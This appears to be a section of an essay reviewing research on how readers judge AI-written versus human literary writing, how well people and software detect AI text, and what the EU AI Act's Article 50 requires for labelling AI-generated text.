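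The human excerpts that the fine-tuned models beat were imitations of authors such as Atwood and Han Kang, for which each writer earned $75. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that they left out the original authors' passages because judges might recognise them or find them online. The models had also trained on an author's complete works, while the writers received twenty sample excerpts and a description of the style with their instructions. The result is still remarkable because the writers were talented and had as long as they liked, but it concerns short imitations with the subject matter supplied.

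The same paper reports the experts' judgments alongside those of a separate group of 131 lay judges, and puts the experts' preference for human writing under ordinary prompting at 82.7%. Three experts judged each pair and the majority decided, which exaggerates any preference, so this figure is not a second, stronger result. If each expert independently picks the human excerpt 73% of the time, a majority of three will pick it about 82% of the time.

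The judges' written reasons help explain the split. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division when they modelled the preferences of 101 readers across five collections of stories. One cluster, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, and another, mostly experts, to how themes develop and emotions change. But the critics and lay readers judged different collections, so some of the difference may come from the stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided that problem by giving both groups the same pairs.

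### Later poetry tests and the meaning of "no difference"

Blind tests of poems by models newer than ChatGPT-3.5 have mostly found accuracy near 50% as well. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) reports one such test, of Hebrew poems by GPT-4. The researchers spent seven months coaching the model like a student in a poetry workshop, introducing a principle, criticising drafts and asking for revisions. It learned to write coherent free verse but never produced consistent rhyme and metre. They then had it generate thirty poems and used eighteen, chosen to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics.

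Tohar and colleagues had fifty humanities students and graduates each judge six poems, three by GPT-4 and three by established poets. The participants labeled 54% of the human poems and 52% of GPT-4's as human-written. The researchers describe the two sets of poems as indistinguishable but say the test does not establish equal literary value.

The test doesn't establish equal detectability either, because it can't rule out a difference in either direction. The difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to 14.5. At the top of that range, readers would be right 57% of the time, a modest but real ability to tell. At the bottom, they would be fooled more often than Porter and Machery's readers, whose difference was about −7 points.

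"No significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and data from a small study may also be compatible with a large one. To show that two things are practically equal, researchers have to say beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. Tohar and colleagues would have needed about 300 participants to narrow the interval to 5 points either side. The Finnish Turing test has the same weakness, because it counted a result not significantly different from chance as a pass. With 36 judges, its interval includes a true accuracy of two-thirds. In the haiku test by Oddi and colleagues, the 49.3% accuracy for GPT-5 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

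The Czech test was larger, with 126 readers, who were right 45.8% of the time. Marklová and colleagues call this chance level. It is slightly lower than Porter and Machery's 46.6%, which is based on far more judgments. The Czech researchers gave GPT-4.5 a one-sentence prompt because they wanted the sort of verse that people will post online with minimal effort. They expect that more careful prompting and selection would improve the poems. Readers' accuracy was near 50% both for these poems and for those from the seven-month workshop, which is a reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of how good the poems were.

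### Evaluations that rely on non-experts' votes

Researchers and developers often compare AI systems by showing people two unlabelled outputs and counting how often they prefer each system's. These votes are easy to collect, and they measure what the voters like on a fairly quick reading. That may be exactly what a developer needs to know about a product aimed at the same people. The votes are weaker evidence of quality in work where trained readers look for something else.

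Adding more readers doesn't fix this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. With so many readers, chance is unlikely to explain the result, but an editor might still disagree with the majority. Pooling different kinds of reader can make the problem worse. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' own experiment, 19 general readers and 3 trained readers judged each pair of excerpts in the ordinary prompting condition. Combining all their votes on quality would put the AI slightly ahead, at about 53%, and hide the fact that the trained readers chose the human excerpt nearly three times in four.

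Developers also train models on people's preferences, so the voters' tastes can shape what the models write. Marco and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training lowered originality by about 30%, as measured by how little of a text one could reassemble from snippets already on the web.

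## Detecting and labelling AI-written text

Recent studies mostly agree with Porter and Machery that ordinary readers are bad at recognising AI-written text. People who often write with language models are much better at it, and the best software is better still, at least for prose.

### How well ordinary readers do

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers had no confidence that people could beat chance. Six studies, with 916 participants, found that people could, and the rest were inconclusive. Text was the hardest to tell apart. Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval for each accuracy figure, and only 2 of the 24 for text lay wholly above 50%, compared with 3 of 7 for images and all 3 for voices.

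Ramos's count of text studies in which people beat chance is too low, because it uses the number of judges as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each judge read. In one study, two people identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two judges, even a perfect score gives a confidence interval that starts at 34%, so the study could not be counted as beating chance.

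Knowing the subject rarely helped readers tell AI-written text from human writing. Twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly classified 54% of manuscripts in their own field, and 17 readers of medical school applications correctly classified 56% of personal statements. A group of 576 Hungarian readers did better, correctly classifying 66% of narrative texts.

The review includes one poetry study, by Holyoak, in which two expert poets both identified the AI poem. Two people guessing at random would both be right a quarter of the time, so this is very little evidence that critics would have done better than Porter and Machery's readers.

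In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate news texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". On average, readers gave human and machine texts almost the same rating, and the researchers conclude that "humans cannot reliably tell". The study is weaker evidence for this than the number of participants suggests.

About 98% of the texts were machine-made, so if readers saw the two kinds in proportion, they made only around fifty judgments of human writing. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, which is now old. The paper's counts also conflict. It reports 2,318 judgments, but 1,054 people judging at least five texts each would have made at least 5,270.

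### Readers who often write with AI

Experience with AI writing seems to help people detect it more than knowledge of the subject does. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid nine freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, the researchers had an AI model write a counterpart with the same title and subtitle and a similar length.

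Four of the freelancers never used language models for writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also called about 52% of the human ones AI. The other five often used language models to write or edit. They caught 92.7% of the AI articles and called only about 3% of the human ones AI. The first group's d-prime was about 0.1 and the second's was about 3.3, compared with −0.15 for the poetry readers. Nobody had trained the five or told them which answers were right.

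The five went on to judge another 240 articles. Some of the AI articles were by models that weren't in the first batch, and the researchers had tried to make some seem more human by paraphrasing them or changing the prompt. Over all 300 articles, the majority of the five was wrong once, when it labelled an AI article as human. The majority labelled all 150 human articles correctly, though with a sample of that size the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

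Individual judges were less reliable. One caught only 59% of the AI articles overall and missed all 30 in the batch designed to seem more human. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The majority vote did so well because the five judges rarely made the same mistake, so the result supports relying on a panel of frequent users rather than on any one of them.

These judges knew which words AI models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The less experienced judges treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human writers made more errors. They noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the poetry readers may have done by taking rhyme as a sign of a human author.

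Porter and Machery found that experience with poetry didn't help their readers recognise AI poems, but they did not test whether experience with chatbots did. Russell and colleagues suggest that chatbot experience might have helped. They studied only five frequent chatbot users, though, and mainly with articles, so it is unclear how well such users would identify AI poems.

### What software can do

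Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether general-purpose AI models can do the same job. They gave each model a single document and asked who had written it, with no web access or other tools. The main comparison used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also detected 97% and flagged none of the human texts. This ability is new. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly identified who wrote the prose only 55% of the time. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so the makers of both detectors had a stake in the result. The datasets are public, so other researchers can check it.

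The false-positive rate matters so much because people may have written most of the texts an editor or teacher checks. Suppose a competition receives 10,000 entries and AI wrote 500 of them. If the error rates in these studies applied, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Who or what checks the entries | AI entries caught, of 500 | Human entries wrongly flagged, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who doesn't write with AI | 284 | 4,900 |
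| Reader who often writes with AI | 464 | 310 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at 0.01% false positives | 485 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at 0.5% false positives | 485 | 48 |

The 0.5% in the last row comes from 812 news articles published after the models came out that Pangram labelled human. Desai and colleagues point out that some of these may be AI articles that Pangram missed, so the true rate could be lower. At 0.5%, about one flagged entry in eleven would be by a person, compared with about one in 500 at 0.01%.

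None of this shows how well AI-written short poems can be detected. The documents averaged 751 words, and Desai and colleagues list peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, Wikipedia and web text, and academic writing, but not poetry. The real poems in Porter and Machery's study all had fewer than thirty lines, and a short text gives a detector less evidence. Even Davis's rule, which sorted those poems well, had a false-positive rate of 12%, which would be far too high for accusing living poets of using AI.

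Rerunning the Pittsburgh experiment with a current AI model as the judge wouldn't settle the question either, because the model would probably recognise the poets. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could name who wrote each of the 15 recent stories by very widely read authors. A fair test would need new poems by little-known poets.

Mixed authorship is harder to label, even in prose. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI model wrote or polished the text, Gemini 4 Carbon classified the prose correctly 79% of the time. Part of the difficulty is deciding what should count as AI-written. The researchers counted any human text that had been through a language model as AI prose, including one dataset's lightest edits, which typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

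### Accusing a writer

In May 2026, the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. Desai and colleagues, who recount the case, argue that Granta was "not naive, but just a few months early". The writer was cleared of misconduct before winning.

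Their results support asking a good current model whether a story is AI-written, but a single answer is of little use unless you know how often that model wrongly flags stories by people. Even a very accurate detector can't show whether a writer used AI in a way the rules forbid. A flag alone is a poor reason to disqualify someone, so it is better to ask for drafts and notes first.

Accusations from readers need even more care. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Of these reviews, 4.4% alleged AI authorship, but among those of books about generative AI, 13 of 37 did. Some reviewers gave checkable evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or generic, much as the poetry readers tended to blame a machine for poems they disliked.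 Dibia did not establish which books AI had written, so the reviews can't show how often these suspicions were right.

### What EU law requires

Porter and Machery suggested that governments consider rules on disclosing the use of AI, though they doubted how much these would help, since people often ignore disclosures. Such rules have applied in the European Union since 2 August 2026, under Article 50 of its AI Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but left the transparency duties in place, with one narrow exception for older generative systems.

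Companies that provide AI systems must give AI-generated text a machine-readable mark so that software can detect where it came from. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so from then on the duty covers both old and new systems. Exemptions include source code and help with standard editing. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject claims that such marking makes AI writing worse.

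People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell readers that a text is AI-generated, but only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or science. Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted on 20 July give "AI-generated fantasy novels" as an example of text outside this duty. By the same reasoning, most poems would be outside it too, though a poem attacking a government's health policy might be a harder case.

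Even a text on a matter of public interest doesn't need a label if it has had proper human review and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including the facts, not just the spelling. The exception no longer applies if AI makes any substantive change after the review. Under the guidelines, a self-published AI book on climate change does not qualify if nobody competent has reviewed it.

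The Act's special rule for artistic work covers only deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic but misleading images, audio or video, so it does not apply to written text. Under this rule, the maker of an evidently artistic or satirical deepfake must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The rule would probably cover a recording of a ChatGPT poem in an imitation of Sylvia Plath's voice, but it would not cover the same poem in print.

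Private, non-professional use is exempt from the Act. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. But someone who publishes a book of ChatGPT's poems in the EU will normally have no duty under Article 50 to tell readers that the poems are AI-generated. To find out, readers would have to run the text through software that can detect the provider's mark.

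### What a label does to readers

A label can help only people who notice it. Porter and Machery's participants clearly did, because they rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, whoever the true author was. But participants in a paid study are more likely to read such a statement than someone scrolling past small print, so the result shows how a label affects people who have noticed it.

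The case for labels is that people who object to AI art often can't recognise it without one, so they can't act on their objection. In the online picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, people with the most negative opinion of AI art still chose an AI-made picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made.

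The penalty for an AI label extends beyond poetry. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI label lowered ratings of paintings and music, and one in which people lowered their ratings of an image after learning that AI had made it. Dibia cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. Dibia also describes research suggesting that trust falls when people think they are seeing a mixture of human and AI content. But Porter and Machery's participants gave lower ratings when they were told that AI had written all ten poems, which was false for half of them, so a label can lower ratings even when people don't believe they are seeing a mixture.

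One interpretation is that people are biased against AI. Porter and Machery's participants rated even a poem's rhythm lower when they thought the author was AI. A label doesn't change a poem's words or rhythm, so participants who did this were misjudging the poem.

The other interpretation, which is close to Benka's, is that people reasonably prefer a human author. Chen and colleagues summarise research suggesting that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to its maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind. A reader who learns that nobody grieved may find a poem about grief less moving, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake. This reasoning fits ratings of how moving or meaningful a poem is better than ratings of its rhythm. However, participants tended to score a poem similarly on every scale, so a reasonable loss of interest could have lowered the rhythm scores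 too. Both interpretations are probably partly true.

Either way, the penalty gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI. Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and others of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction titles sold on Amazon. It found that books with substantial amounts of detected AI text were selling on a commercial scale, and that none of them disclosed the use of AI. If labels depend on writers disclosing AI use, readers can infer very little from the absence of a label.
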